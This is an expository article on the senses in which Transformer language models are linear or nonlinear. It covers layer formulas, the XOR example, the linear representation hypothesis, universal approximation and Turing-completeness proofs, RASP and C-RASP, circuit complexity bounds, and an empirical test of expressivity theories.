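# Linear and nonlinear descriptions of Transformer computation in interpreting language models

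## The Transformer layer and four meanings of "linear"

Almost all large language models use a neural-network architecture called the Transformer. A Transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector of a few hundred to tens of thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers in the layers' matrices are set by training, not chosen by a programmer for a purpose, so reading the code that runs a model is not enough to understand how the model gets from a question to an answer. Interpretability researchers try to find that out by examining the vectors and matrices.

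Some researchers describe a Transformer's stack of layers as close to a chain of linear maps, each of which a single matrix can express. Others describe it as a store of programs that can transform vectors in arbitrarily complicated ways. The choice matters because researchers can replace a nearly linear layer with a matrix, multiply it by the matrices for neighbouring layers and study the product. If the layer is far from linear, that product does not describe what the model does.

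A function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(cx) = c·f(x) for every number c. Every linear function between vectors can be written as multiplication by a fixed matrix. Adding a fixed vector gives an affine map, which machine-learning papers usually also call linear. Most importantly here, a given change to the input of either kind of function has the same effect on the output, whatever the rest of the input is.

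### Inside one layer

A Transformer holds a vector, called a hidden state, for each token position at each layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term residual stream for this vector as it changes through the layers at a single position. The residual stream is a running sum that starts as the token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for that token. Each layer has two blocks, and each block adds its output, called the update, to the sum. The attention block brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward block transforms each position's vector separately.

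The table below shows one layer with normalisation before each block, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in *Speech and Language Processing* as the most common version. The hidden state at position i enters as xᵢ and leaves as hᵢ. Q, K, V, O, W₁ and W₂ are matrices that stay fixed after training.

| Step | Formula | Linear in its own input? |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | nᵢ = LN(xᵢ) = γ·(xᵢ − μ)/s + β | Yes, except for the division by s |
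| Queries, keys, values | qᵢ = Q nᵢ, kⱼ = K nⱼ, vⱼ = V nⱼ | Yes |
| Attention weights | αᵢⱼ = softmax of qᵢ·kⱼ/√dₖ over all j ≤ i | No |
| Output of one attention head | aᵢ = O·(sum over j ≤ i of αᵢⱼ vⱼ) | Yes, for given weights αᵢⱼ |
| Residual addition | oᵢ = xᵢ + (sum of aᵢ over all heads) | Yes |
| Feed-forward block | fᵢ = W₂ g(W₁ LN(oᵢ) + b₁) + b₂ | No: g and LN are nonlinear |
| Residual addition | hᵢ = oᵢ + fᵢ | Yes |

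In the normalisation, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own entries, while γ and β are learned constants. The attention block contains several parallel heads, each with its own matrices. A head scores every position up to and including the current one by comparing that position's key with the current position's query. It divides the scores by the square root of dₖ, the number of entries in a key, to keep them moderate. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. In the feed-forward block, g is the activation function, applied to each entry of a vector separately. The simplest choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The feed-forward block is usually wider than the stream. In the original Transformer, it expanded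 vectors of 512 numbers to 2,048 before shrinking them again. After the last layer, the model applies one more normalisation and then the unembedding, a matrix that turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts these scores into probabilities.

Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication and addition. The few nonlinear operations differ a good deal in how much trouble they cause, and division by the standard deviation causes the least. It is nonlinear because doubling a hidden state leaves the normalised vector unchanged, whereas a linear function would double its output. But the division only rescales the vector, and Elhage and colleagues point out that, apart from this varying scale factor, the normalisation is an affine map that one can fold into the next matrix.

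Attention would be nonlinear even without the softmax, because it multiplies together queries, keys and values that all come from the same hidden states. A head is linear only if the attention weights are held fixed. It then multiplies the vector at each position by a single matrix, O·V, and takes a weighted average of the results. Elhage and colleagues use this to separate which positions a head draws on from what it carries over from them. The attention weights determine the positions and depend nonlinearly on the hidden states, while the fixed matrix O·V determines what is carried over.

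Elhage and colleagues write that the residual stream, the channel between the blocks, "has a deeply linear structure". Every block reads its input from the stream through one matrix and adds its output back through another, with no activation function on the stream itself. One can therefore multiply the output matrix of an early block by the input matrix of a much later one to get the "virtual weights" that connect them. One can also rotate the whole space of hidden states, and all the matrices with it, without changing the model's behaviour. The blocks themselves are still nonlinear. The detailed results come from toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks, and Elhage and colleagues call their limited success with feed-forward blocks a major weakness.

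### Why the nonlinear steps matter

Suppose a network had only linear layers. Two of them in a row compute

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

which is again one matrix and one fixed vector. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, give this derivation and conclude that a multilayer network without nonlinear activation functions is only a single-layer network in another notation. The residual additions of a Transformer do not change the result, since x + Wx is (I + W)x, where I is the identity matrix. Nor would attention with weights that never varied, because it would amount to one large matrix acting on the vectors of all positions together. Ninety-six such layers could do exactly what one can.

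A single linear layer cannot compute XOR ("exclusive or"), a function that takes two values, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The word "not" has a similar effect in ordinary language, since it makes a favourable remark unfavourable and an unfavourable remark favourable. For any affine function f, the sum f(0,0) + f(1,1) equals f(0,1) + f(1,0). For XOR the first sum is 0 and the second is 2, so no affine function fits. Adding a threshold to the output does not help, because f(0,0) and f(1,1) would have to fall below the threshold and the other two values above it, and then the sums could not be equal. Minsky and Papert published a proof of this limit for a single artificial neuron in 1969.

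One layer of ReLU units is enough to escape it:

XOR(a, b) = ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1).

| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This is a standard textbook network. Kang's lecture slides, *Deep Feedforward Networks*, give it in matrix form, with a first matrix of all ones, offsets of 0 and −1, and output weights of 1 and −2. It has the same form as a Transformer's feed-forward block but has two units instead of thousands. The middle columns of the table show why it works. The inputs (0,1) and (1,0), which have the same answer, both map to (1,0), while (0,0) stays where it was and (1,1) moves to (2,1). A straight line can then separate the two answers, so a linear output step is enough.

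### Vector programs or nearly linear layers

An activation function thus allows a Transformer to be strongly nonlinear. *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) proved that, with enough layers, Transformers with trainable position vectors can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function on a bounded domain. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and researchers disagree about how much of this capacity for nonlinearity trained models use.

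In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (October 2023), the AI researcher François Chollet starts from word2vec, a model Mikolov and colleagues built at Google in 2013 that assigns a vector to every word. They found that arithmetic on these vectors could carry meaning. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a point close to "queen", as if adding a single "gender vector" turned male nouns into their female counterparts. Word vectors do much worse on broader sets of analogies, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Chollet argues that large language models go beyond such linear transformations and store functions so complex that he prefers to call them vector programs: "highly non-linear functions that map the latent embedding space unto itself". He compares a request to rewrite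 a poem in the style of Shakespeare to a database query, in which part of the prompt points to a program and the poem and the name "Shakespeare" are its inputs. A slightly different wording would point to a slightly different program, so Chollet regards prompt engineering as a search through program space.

Chollet offers this as "only a mental model", one of several, and reports no measurements to support it. It would be unfair to call the post a failed scientific hypothesis if some layer turned out to be nearly linear. Even in Chollet's account, self-attention builds each new space by "linearly recombining" vectors from the previous one.

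In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) compared the hidden states of successive layers in GPT, LLaMA, OPT, BLOOM and other models. They found that a linear map predicts one layer's states from the previous layer's almost perfectly, and concluded that the operation of Transformers "may be more linear than previously assumed". The main qualification, stated in the abstract, is that the fit gets worse without the part of the residual stream that each layer merely passes on.

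Chollet calls the function that a whole model computes from prompt to answer "highly non-linear". Razzhigaev and colleagues call the Transformer "secretly linear", but they compare vectors one layer apart, so both descriptions could be right about the same model.

### Four claims under one word

Papers in this literature use "linear" for at least four different claims, which a toy model helps to distinguish. The model's hidden state starts as (a, b, 0), where a and b are each 0 or 1 and all four combinations are equally frequent. One feed-forward block, made of the two ReLU units above, adds XOR(a, b) to the third coordinate, giving (a, b, XOR(a, b)). The third coordinate is the model's answer, and there is no normalisation. The answer is a nonlinear function of the input, yet all four claims hold for this model or a slightly enlarged version of it.

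*One fixed map approximates a layer across inputs.* To test this, a researcher records the vectors that enter and leave a layer on many tokens, then finds the single matrix and offset that predict the outputs from the inputs with the smallest total squared error. Razzhigaev and colleagues fitted such maps to whole layers. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted them to feed-forward blocks alone. In the small model GPT-2, the map predicted one block's output almost perfectly but captured less than a quarter of the variance in another's.

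In the toy model, the best affine prediction of XOR(a, b) is the constant ½, which captures none of its variation. If the hidden state had 97 more coordinates that varied independently, each as much as a and b do, and the block left them unchanged, a fixed linear map would reproduce 99 of the 100 coordinates exactly. It would therefore account for 99% of the variance of the new hidden state, but still capture none of the variation in XOR, on which the model's answer depends entirely. If a fixed map fitted every layer exactly on every input, the collapse argument would apply and everything up to the final normalisation and softmax would be linear. A close fit does not guarantee this, because squared error weights coordinates by how much they vary, and the model's output may depend on one that varies little. Small errors can also build up over dozens of layers.

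*The computation is linear at a single input once its nonlinear factors are frozen.* ReLU(z) equals m·z, where m is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For the input (0,1), the toy model's two factors are 1 and 0, so its formula reduces to a + b, which correctly gives 1. For (1,1), both factors are 1, and the formula becomes (a + b) − 2(a + b − 1), or 2 − a − b, which correctly gives 0. Each formula is affine and exact at its own input, but the formula for (0,1) gives 2 at (1,1), where the correct output is 0.

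Holding a full-sized model's attention weights, normalisation factors and activation factors constant at their values on one text likewise gives a matrix, called the detached Jacobian. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this matrix reproduces the output vectors of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 with a relative error of about one in a million. The matrix is therefore a faithful record of the computation on that text, but it is weak evidence that the model is linear, because the same method reproduces XOR exactly. The model's nonlinearity appears in how the matrix changes from one text to the next.

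*A feature is represented as a direction.* A feature is a property of the input that hidden states carry, such as the gender of a noun or the sentiment of a review. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) state the claim as an equation in which the hidden state equals z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ, where each z is the value of one feature in the text and each a is that feature's direction, a fixed vector. The gender vector is the classic example. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

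Papers on the linear representation hypothesis do not all mean the same thing by it, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family". The strong form is that all the features a network uses are directions, so a single counterexample is enough to refute it. The weak form is that some features are directions, and it is hard to imagine a result that would count against that. Park and colleagues give another formulation for pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". They distinguish three properties: whether the differences between the paired words lie in a shared subspace, whether a linear probe can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector can change it. They proved that the three fit together under a suitable definition of the angle between vectors, but Lee and colleagues stress that the proof covers only the last layer,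 just before the unembedding.

The toy model satisfies even the strong form of the hypothesis. After the block, its hidden state is a·(1,0,0) + b·(0,1,0) + XOR(a, b)·(0,0,1), so each of the three features has its own direction. A nonlinear function produced this layout, which is consistent with the hypothesis because the hypothesis concerns only how hidden states are laid out.

*A linear decoder can read a feature.* This means there is a fixed vector b whose inner product with the hidden state is close to the feature's value on every text of interest. Garg and colleagues call this linear accessibility. It is a stronger condition than representation by a direction, though many authors have treated the two as the same. Suppose three features, exactly one of which is present at a time, are represented by three vectors of length 1 in a plane, each 120 degrees from the others. The hidden state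 then determines which feature is present. But the three vectors add up to zero, so the values that any linear decoder returns for them must also add up to zero, and can never be 1, 0 and 0.

Garg and colleagues showed that if a text has at most k of m possible features, hidden states with on the order of k·log(m/k) coordinates are enough for a nonlinear decoder to recover them. A linear decoder needs a number of coordinates that grows almost as fast as the square of k. The paper also shows that the best vector for reading a feature need not point along the feature's own direction, because it has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features to keep them from disturbing the reading.

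In the toy model, a linear decoder with a threshold can read XOR(a, b) correctly for at most three of the four inputs before the block. After the block, a linear decoder gets all four right by taking the third coordinate, because of the nonlinear step in between. Similarly, when a linear decoder fails on the hidden states of one layer of a real model and succeeds on those of the next, either attention has brought the feature in from another position or the layer has computed something that no linear map could.

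## Establishing what the architecture can and cannot compute

Proofs that reach different conclusions about what Transformers can compute are compatible because they make different assumptions about input length, model size, numerical precision and how many times the model runs through its layers. People who say that a Transformer can compute anything are usually relying on a theorem, most often the one by Yun and colleagues. Other proofs reach conclusions that sound even stronger, while some show that certain Transformers cannot tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

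### A network for every continuous function

Yun and colleagues proved two theorems about approximating sequence-to-sequence functions, which take n vectors of d numbers each and return n vectors of the same size.

Theorem 2 covers functions that are continuous, zero outside a bounded region, and permutation equivariant, meaning that reordering the input vectors reorders the output vectors in the same way. For every such function f and every tolerance ε > 0, some Transformer g is within distance ε of f. Theorem 3, the result from the previous section, drops equivariance, so that word order can matter, and requires only continuity on a compact (closed and bounded) domain. The Transformer in this theorem also adds to each input vector a trainable vector that depends only on the input's position.

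Both theorems fix n and d in advance. The distance between f and g is (∫‖f(X) − g(X)‖ₚᵖ dX)^(1/p) for some finite p ≥ 1. This is a kind of average, so g may be far from f on a small part of the domain. However large n and d are, each block has only two attention heads, whose queries, keys and values are single numbers, and a feed-forward network with four hidden units. Only the number of blocks is unlimited. The blocks contain no normalisation, and each position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones.

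The proof first cuts the domain into cubes of width δ and replaces f with a function that is constant on each cube. Since f is continuous, the error can be made as small as one likes by using small enough cubes. The network then only has to identify the cube containing an input and return that cube's value. A series of feed-forward layers identifies the cube by rounding each coordinate to a multiple of δ. With δ = 0.1, for example, they round 0.237 to 0.2.

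Attention then has to compute a contextual mapping, which assigns a different number to each position of a sequence and never uses the same number for two different sequences. (In Theorem 2, reorderings of one sequence count as the same.) Yun and colleagues illustrate the need for such a mapping with the sentences "I am happy" and "I am Bob". Feed-forward blocks treat each position separately, so they can return different outputs for the two occurrences of "I" only if attention has already made their vectors different. Averaging the tokens would not be enough, because different sequences can have the same average.

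The proof builds a contextual mapping from an operation called the selective shift. At each position, one attention head returns the largest number in the sequence if that position's number is above a threshold, and the smallest if it is below. A second head does the same with a slightly higher threshold, and the block subtracts its output from the first head's. The difference is zero except at positions whose number lies between the two thresholds, where it equals the largest number minus the smallest. The block multiplies this difference by a large constant and adds the result to the residual stream, which raises one chosen value and leaves the others unchanged.

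In an example with d = 1 and δ = 0.1, two sequences of two tokens both start with 0.2, which stands for "I".

| Stage | First sequence | Second sequence |
|---|---|---|
| After rounding | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.6 |
| After shifting the first number | 3.2, 0.5 | 4.2, 0.6 |
| After shifting the second number | 3.2, 27.5 | 4.2, 36.6 |
| After a last layer that adds 1,000 times the maximum | 27,503.2, 27,527.5 | 36,604.2, 36,636.6 |

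Each shift adds ten times the gap between the largest and smallest numbers at that moment. The token 0.2 ends up as 27,503.2 in one sequence and 36,604.2 in the other. Yun and colleagues prove that such numbers are never equal.

After the contextual mapping, the network has one feed-forward layer for each number the mapping can produce. Each layer adds a vector only when its number appears, and that vector turns the hidden state into the desired output.

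Up to this point the proof uses a modified Transformer. Its attention uses hardmax, which gives all the attention to the position with the highest score, and its activation functions are piecewise linear, with at most three pieces and possible jumps between them. The last step replaces these with the softmax and ReLU of the real architecture. Softmax approaches hardmax as the scores grow, so large enough weights make the two almost equal. Four ReLU units can approximate each of the modified activation functions, which is why the feed-forward blocks need four hidden units.

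The network constructed for Theorem 2 returns zero if two of its rounded input vectors are equal. This failure has little effect on the averaged distance because such inputs fill a negligible part of a continuous space, but they include any sentence that uses the same word twice. Theorem 3 avoids the problem because its position vectors add 0 to every coordinate at the first position, 1 at the second and so on, so vectors at different positions stay distinct.

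### What the construction costs

For d greater than 1, the network encodes the d rounded coordinates of a vector as the digits of one number. It needs one attention layer for each value this number can take, plus the last layer, for a total of δ^(−d) + 1. With δ = 0.1, that is 101 layers for d = 2, about 10¹⁰ for d = 10, and about 10⁵¹² for d = 512, the vector size of the original Transformer. The network in Theorem 3 needs n·δ^(−d) + 1 attention layers because the numbers at each position have their own range.

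The feed-forward layers that assign the outputs are far more numerous. Yun and colleagues give a depth on the order of n(1/δ)^(dn)/n! blocks for Theorem 2, with on the order of d parameters per block. Three tokens with d = 2 and δ = 0.1 require about 500,000 blocks, and ten tokens with d = 10 and the same δ require about 3 × 10⁹⁴. The depth for Theorem 3 is not divided by n!, because the network can no longer treat reordered inputs alike.

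A cleverer proof could not remove this waste, because continuity alone puts no limit on how fast a function changes from one cube to the next. In the worst case, a network has to store a separate output for every cube, and Yun and colleagues show that their parameter count has the best possible order of growth for continuous functions. The network is in effect a lookup table that records a function's values one by one, so it can represent any of them but is just as large for one with a simple rule. Yun and colleagues doubt that practical Transformers, which have a fixed depth, can implement contextual mappings exactly as the proof defines them.

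### Turing completeness and programmable loops

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It follows a finite table of rules to move a head along an unlimited tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. A class of networks is Turing complete if it recognises exactly the sets of strings that Turing machines recognise. Turing completeness does not imply universal approximation, or vice versa. Universal approximation concerns continuous functions on sequences of a fixed length, while Turing completeness concerns discrete strings of every length.

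Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that Transformers with position vectors are Turing complete by showing how to construct one that simulates a given Turing machine. One encoder layer reads the input, and three decoder layers produce, for each step of the machine, a vector that records the machine's state and the symbol under its head. The first decoder layer applies the machine's rules. The second uses attention over the past moves to compute the head's new position. The third uses attention to find the last step at which the head was on that cell, and copies the symbol the machine wrote there. For a machine with |Q| states and |Σ| symbols, the vectors need only 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11 numbers.

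Such a small network can do so much because it runs once for every step of the machine and its numbers are fractions of unlimited precision. Without position vectors, this kind of Transformer cannot distinguish inputs in which the symbols occur in the same proportions. It treats "ab" and "aabb" alike, so it cannot determine whether the number of a's is even. If precision is fixed, there are only finitely many position vectors. Pérez and colleagues point out that these only enlarge the alphabet, so the same limitation applies and the Transformer is no longer Turing complete.

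Later proofs weakened the assumptions. The construction by Pérez and colleagues relies on hardmax. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof for softmax attention. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reduced the precision of the attention weights to a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the machine's running time or memory. For a trillion steps, that double logarithm is about 5. All of these proofs still use intermediate steps, which in a language model correspond to a chain of thought, the tokens that the model writes before its answer and then reads again.

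In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) built a network closer to an ordinary computer. Its input is a sequence containing a list of commands, a memory and a scratchpad. The network transforms the whole sequence, then takes the result as its next input, repeating this in a loop. Every command has the form SUBLEQ(a, b, c), which subtracts the number at address a from the number at address b, stores the result at b, and jumps to command c if the result is zero or less. Any program can be written with this one instruction. A Transformer with nine layers and two heads can execute the instruction, and longer programs need more loops but no extra layers.

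In this design, softmax attention reads from memory and the ReLU feed-forward blocks make decisions. Addresses are lists of +1s and −1s, and the inner product of two addresses is largest when they are equal. An attention head therefore compares the address on the scratchpad with all the others, and a steep softmax picks out the match. To make a decision, the feed-forward blocks first compute 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), which for a whole number x is 1 if x is zero or less and 0 otherwise. Other ReLU units use this result to choose between the address of the next command and the address c. No linear map could make that choice, because the effect of each address on the output depends on x.

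This comes close to Chollet's picture of a prompt that calls up a stored program. Giannou and colleagues suggest that models such as GPT-3 may run similar subroutines, but they advise caution because their way of choosing weights "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained". Ordinary language models also lack the loop, since they pass on one new token at a time rather than a whole rewritten memory.

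### RASP and C-RASP

A programmer can learn little from lookup tables and simulated machines about which tasks suit a Transformer. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) therefore designed a small programming language, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP), whose operations are modelled on the parts of a Transformer layer. Every RASP program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions (0, 1, 2 and so on), and turns them into other sequences of the same length.

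| Operation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Element-wise operation | Applies a function at each position separately | Adding 1 to the positions of "hi" gives 1, 2 |
| select | Marks, for each position, all positions that satisfy a condition | "Position is smaller than mine" marks everything earlier |
| aggregate | Averages a sequence over the marked positions | Averaging 10, 20, 30 over the first one, two and three positions gives 10, 15, 20 |
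| selector_width | Counts the marked positions | "Same token as mine" gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 for "hello" |

Reversing a string takes two lines in RASP. In a string of length n, position i selects position n − 1 − i, and aggregate copies the token from there. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler from RASP to Transformer weights. It maps sequences to the residual stream, element-wise operations to feed-forward blocks, and a select followed by an aggregate to an attention head. One can therefore tell from a RASP program how many heads and layers are enough for a task.

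RASP strictly limits how information moves between positions. Whether one position selects another depends only on that pair, and programs cannot contain loops whose length depends on the input. RASP hardly restricts what is computed at a single position, which Weiss and colleagues justify with the classical theorem that a wide enough feed-forward network can approximate practically any function. A short RASP program may therefore require a very large feed-forward block, so the program's length does not reliably indicate the size of the model needed to run it.

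Training does not reliably find such programs either. Weiss and colleagues wrote a RASP program that counts, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does. A Transformer with two layers and two heads reached 99.9% accuracy on this task with attention patterns like the program's, but they had trained it on those patterns as well as on the answers. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that on other tasks the match between trained attention and RASP programs varied, and was only partial for string reversal.

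Several variants of RASP are meant to fit Transformers more closely. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) restricts the language further and lets information flow only from earlier to later positions, to describe what models learn and not only what they can represent. Researchers use another variant, D-RASP, when extracting programs from trained weights. C-RASP, short for counting RASP, has the firmest theoretical basis.

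A C-RASP program works with truth values and whole numbers at each position. It can test which token stands there, combine truth values with "and", "or" and "not", add numbers, compare them, and count the positions so far at which some condition is true. Writing #[…] for this count, majority is the comparison #[token is 1] ≥ #[token is 0]. A string of brackets is balanced if two conditions are true at the last position:

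#[token is "("] = #[token is ")"]

#[ #[token is ")"] > #[token is "("] ] = 0

The second line counts the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening brackets so far, and this count must be zero. C-RASP cannot express parity, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even.

*Counting Like Transformers* (2024) shows that C-RASP is exactly as expressive as a counting logic, and that every formula of this logic translates into a softmax Transformer. An attention head can count with query and key matrices of zero. All scores are then equal, and the head returns the fraction of positions so far at which a condition is true. Because its attention weights are fixed, the head is a linear map on the sequence. These Transformers therefore move information between positions linearly, and their only nonlinearity is in the comparisons, which the feed-forward blocks compute.

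C-RASP becomes much stronger with a chain of thought. Jiang and colleagues used its counts to simulate counter machines, an alternative to Turing machines that stores everything in a few whole numbers, which makes parity easy to compute. Over a one-letter alphabet, C-RASP with a chain of thought can recognise everything a Turing machine can, but over larger alphabets it cannot even recognise palindromes. Adding information about the relative positions of tokens removes this limit. Jiang and colleagues also proved that an idealised learner that prefers simple Transformers would find a correct solution from inputs of bounded length, though real training is not guaranteed to find one.

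### Limits on a single forward pass

A forward pass is one run through the layers and produces the next token. The proofs of Turing completeness use one pass for each step of the computation. Without intermediate steps, a model has only a fixed number of layers to process an input of any length. Computer scientists studied this situation in Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates, long before Transformers.

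AC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve, where a gate may have any number of inputs and the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input length. TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough. One threshold gate can compute majority, and several together can compute parity. If Tₖ is 1 when at least k inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, then parity equals T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − T₄ and so on, which extends the XOR formula from two inputs to many. Furst, Saxe and Sipser, and independently Ajtai, showed in the early 1980s that neither majority nor parity is in AC⁰.

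*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) summarises how these classes relate to Transformers. Hao, Angluin and Frank proved in 2022 that AC⁰ circuits can simulate a Transformer whose heads each attend to exactly one position, so such a model cannot compute majority or parity for inputs of every length. The hardmax of Pérez and colleagues is more powerful because it averages over all positions that tie for the highest score. Softmax attention can average over the whole input, so it can compute majority. Merrill, Sabharwal and others showed that TC⁰ circuits can simulate softmax Transformers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length.

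These are upper bounds. A Transformer cannot solve a problem outside TC⁰ in a single pass, and Transformers with fixed precision also cannot solve some problems inside it. Finding the final order of five objects after an arbitrarily long list of rearrangements is probably outside TC⁰. No Transformer of constant depth can solve this problem in a single pass if TC⁰ differs from a larger class called NC¹, as complexity theorists expect.

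The circuit bounds are consistent with universal approximation. Yun and colleagues prove that a network can approximate any continuous function, including one that agrees with parity on strings of zeros and ones, but they use a different network for each input length, and its size grows very rapidly with length. The circuit bounds concern one model, with a fixed number of layers, that handles all lengths. They don't rule out any function on inputs of up to, say, 100 bits, because a large enough model could store the answers in a table.

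### Seven theories and what training finds

Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven theories with the behaviour of trained models. Each theory predicts whether a task is easy or hard, and the researchers derived any predictions missing from the literature. The tasks included majority, parity, looking up a position in a list, binary addition, matching brackets, and finding paths in graphs. Another was k-hop induction, in which the model finds the previous occurrence of the current symbol, moves to the symbol after it, and repeats this k times.

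The first of three experiments trained small Transformers with four layers, four heads and vectors of 256 numbers, and tested them on inputs of the same size as in training. Inputs ranged from 8 to 256 items, and training sets from 256 to 65,536 examples. The second trained models on inputs of at most 32 items and tested them on up to 256, using 27 combinations of model size and position encoding. These two experiments used five random seeds per configuration. The third tested five pretrained models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on inputs of up to 128 items with reasoning switched off. A task counted as easy if at least one model reached 90% accuracy at the largest size. For most tasks, accuracy was scaled so that the best constant answer scored 0% and perfect performance scored 100%. In the second experiment, the same trained model had to pass at every size.

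The table shows what each theory predicts for majority and parity, and how many of its predictions matched the results of each experiment. For comparison, the last row gives the score of a rule that predicts every task is hard.

| Theory | What it assumes | Majority | Parity | Same length | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each head picks one earlier position | Hard | Hard | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
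| AC⁰ | Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates | Hard | Hard | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | The same with threshold gates | Easy | Easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | Positions share information only by counting | Easy | Hard | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | A few rounds of short messages between positions, unlimited computation at each | Easy | Easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
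| BAPO | Later text receives a short summary of earlier text and a few of its tokens | Hard | Easy | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | Training fails if changing almost any single bit changes the answer | Easy | Hard | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Every task is hard | | Hard | Hard | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

No theory matched all the results. Altabaa and colleagues stress that predictions of hardness were much more accurate than predictions of ease. In the same-length experiment, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions were right, compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" ones. Part of the difference comes from the tasks, since 11 of the 19 turned out to be hard. Calling every task hard is more accurate than TC⁰ and MPC in the first experiment, and more accurate than all seven theories on the pretrained models. Still, with this share of hard tasks, only about 23 of the 40 "hard" predictions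 would be right by chance.

The "easy" predictions that failed did so for the same reason. An "easy" prediction rests either on weights constructed by hand or, for TC⁰, only on the absence of a proof that the task is impossible, and neither shows whether training will find a solution. Every theory that covers 2-hop and 3-hop induction, except C-RASP, predicts that these tasks are easy, but the small models solved the two-hop version only at 8 symbols and never solved the three-hop version. They also did not learn to detect whether a given connection occurs in a graph when they trained on the final answer alone. They learned this task when the query came first and training also gave the correct answer for each connection in the list.

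Parity is the clearest case. On strings of eight bits, with 65,536 training examples, the small models got between 49.7% and 59.1% of a sample of their own training examples right, where guessing gets 50%. Only 256 such strings exist. Moreover, suitable weights are easy to write down. One head that averages over all positions gives the number of ones, s, up to a constant factor, and parity is then

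ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − … − 2·ReLU(s − 7),

up to a final term, 2·ReLU(s − 8), that is zero for eight bits. This takes eight hidden units, and each feed-forward block in these models had 1,024. (They used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, which can approximate it closely.) The architecture had ample capacity, and training did not find the weights.

Theories based on star-free languages, AC⁰ and C-RASP all predict that parity is hard because no single model can compute it at every length. As Altabaa and colleagues point out, this does not explain a failure at length eight. Hahn and Rofin's sensitivity theory explains it better. Flipping any one bit changes the parity, and for functions this sensitive, the weights that work are isolated points, where changing the weights slightly ruins the result. Training improves weights in small steps, so it easily misses these points.

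Wrong predictions that a task is hard show which abilities a theory has left out. Small models learned majority and still solved it at eight times the training length, contrary to the theories in which a head picks out single positions. They also learned 1-hop induction, which is predicted to be hard under C-RASP because its uniform averages cannot look up a position by its content. Altabaa and colleagues proved that replacing content-dependent attention with linear averages over positions can require a much longer program. For a family of lookup tasks with a size parameter m, a C-RASP program must have length at least on the order of 2ᵐ/m, whereas one softmax head needs only vectors whose size is proportional to m.

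The pretrained models reliably solved only two kinds of task, both of which amount to checking whether a particular item is present. They failed at the majority task on long inputs, although much smaller models had learned it. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks on inputs of up to 128 items, which fits the theory that intermediate steps extend what a Transformer can compute.

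### What "arbitrary" may mean

The claim that a Transformer can compute arbitrary transformations is true in two senses. For inputs of a fixed length, some Transformer can approximate any given continuous function, though it may need an impractical number of layers. For inputs of any length, some Transformer can carry out any computation, provided it can generate as many intermediate steps as needed and its numerical precision can grow. The claim is false for a single pass through a fixed-depth model that must handle inputs of every length.

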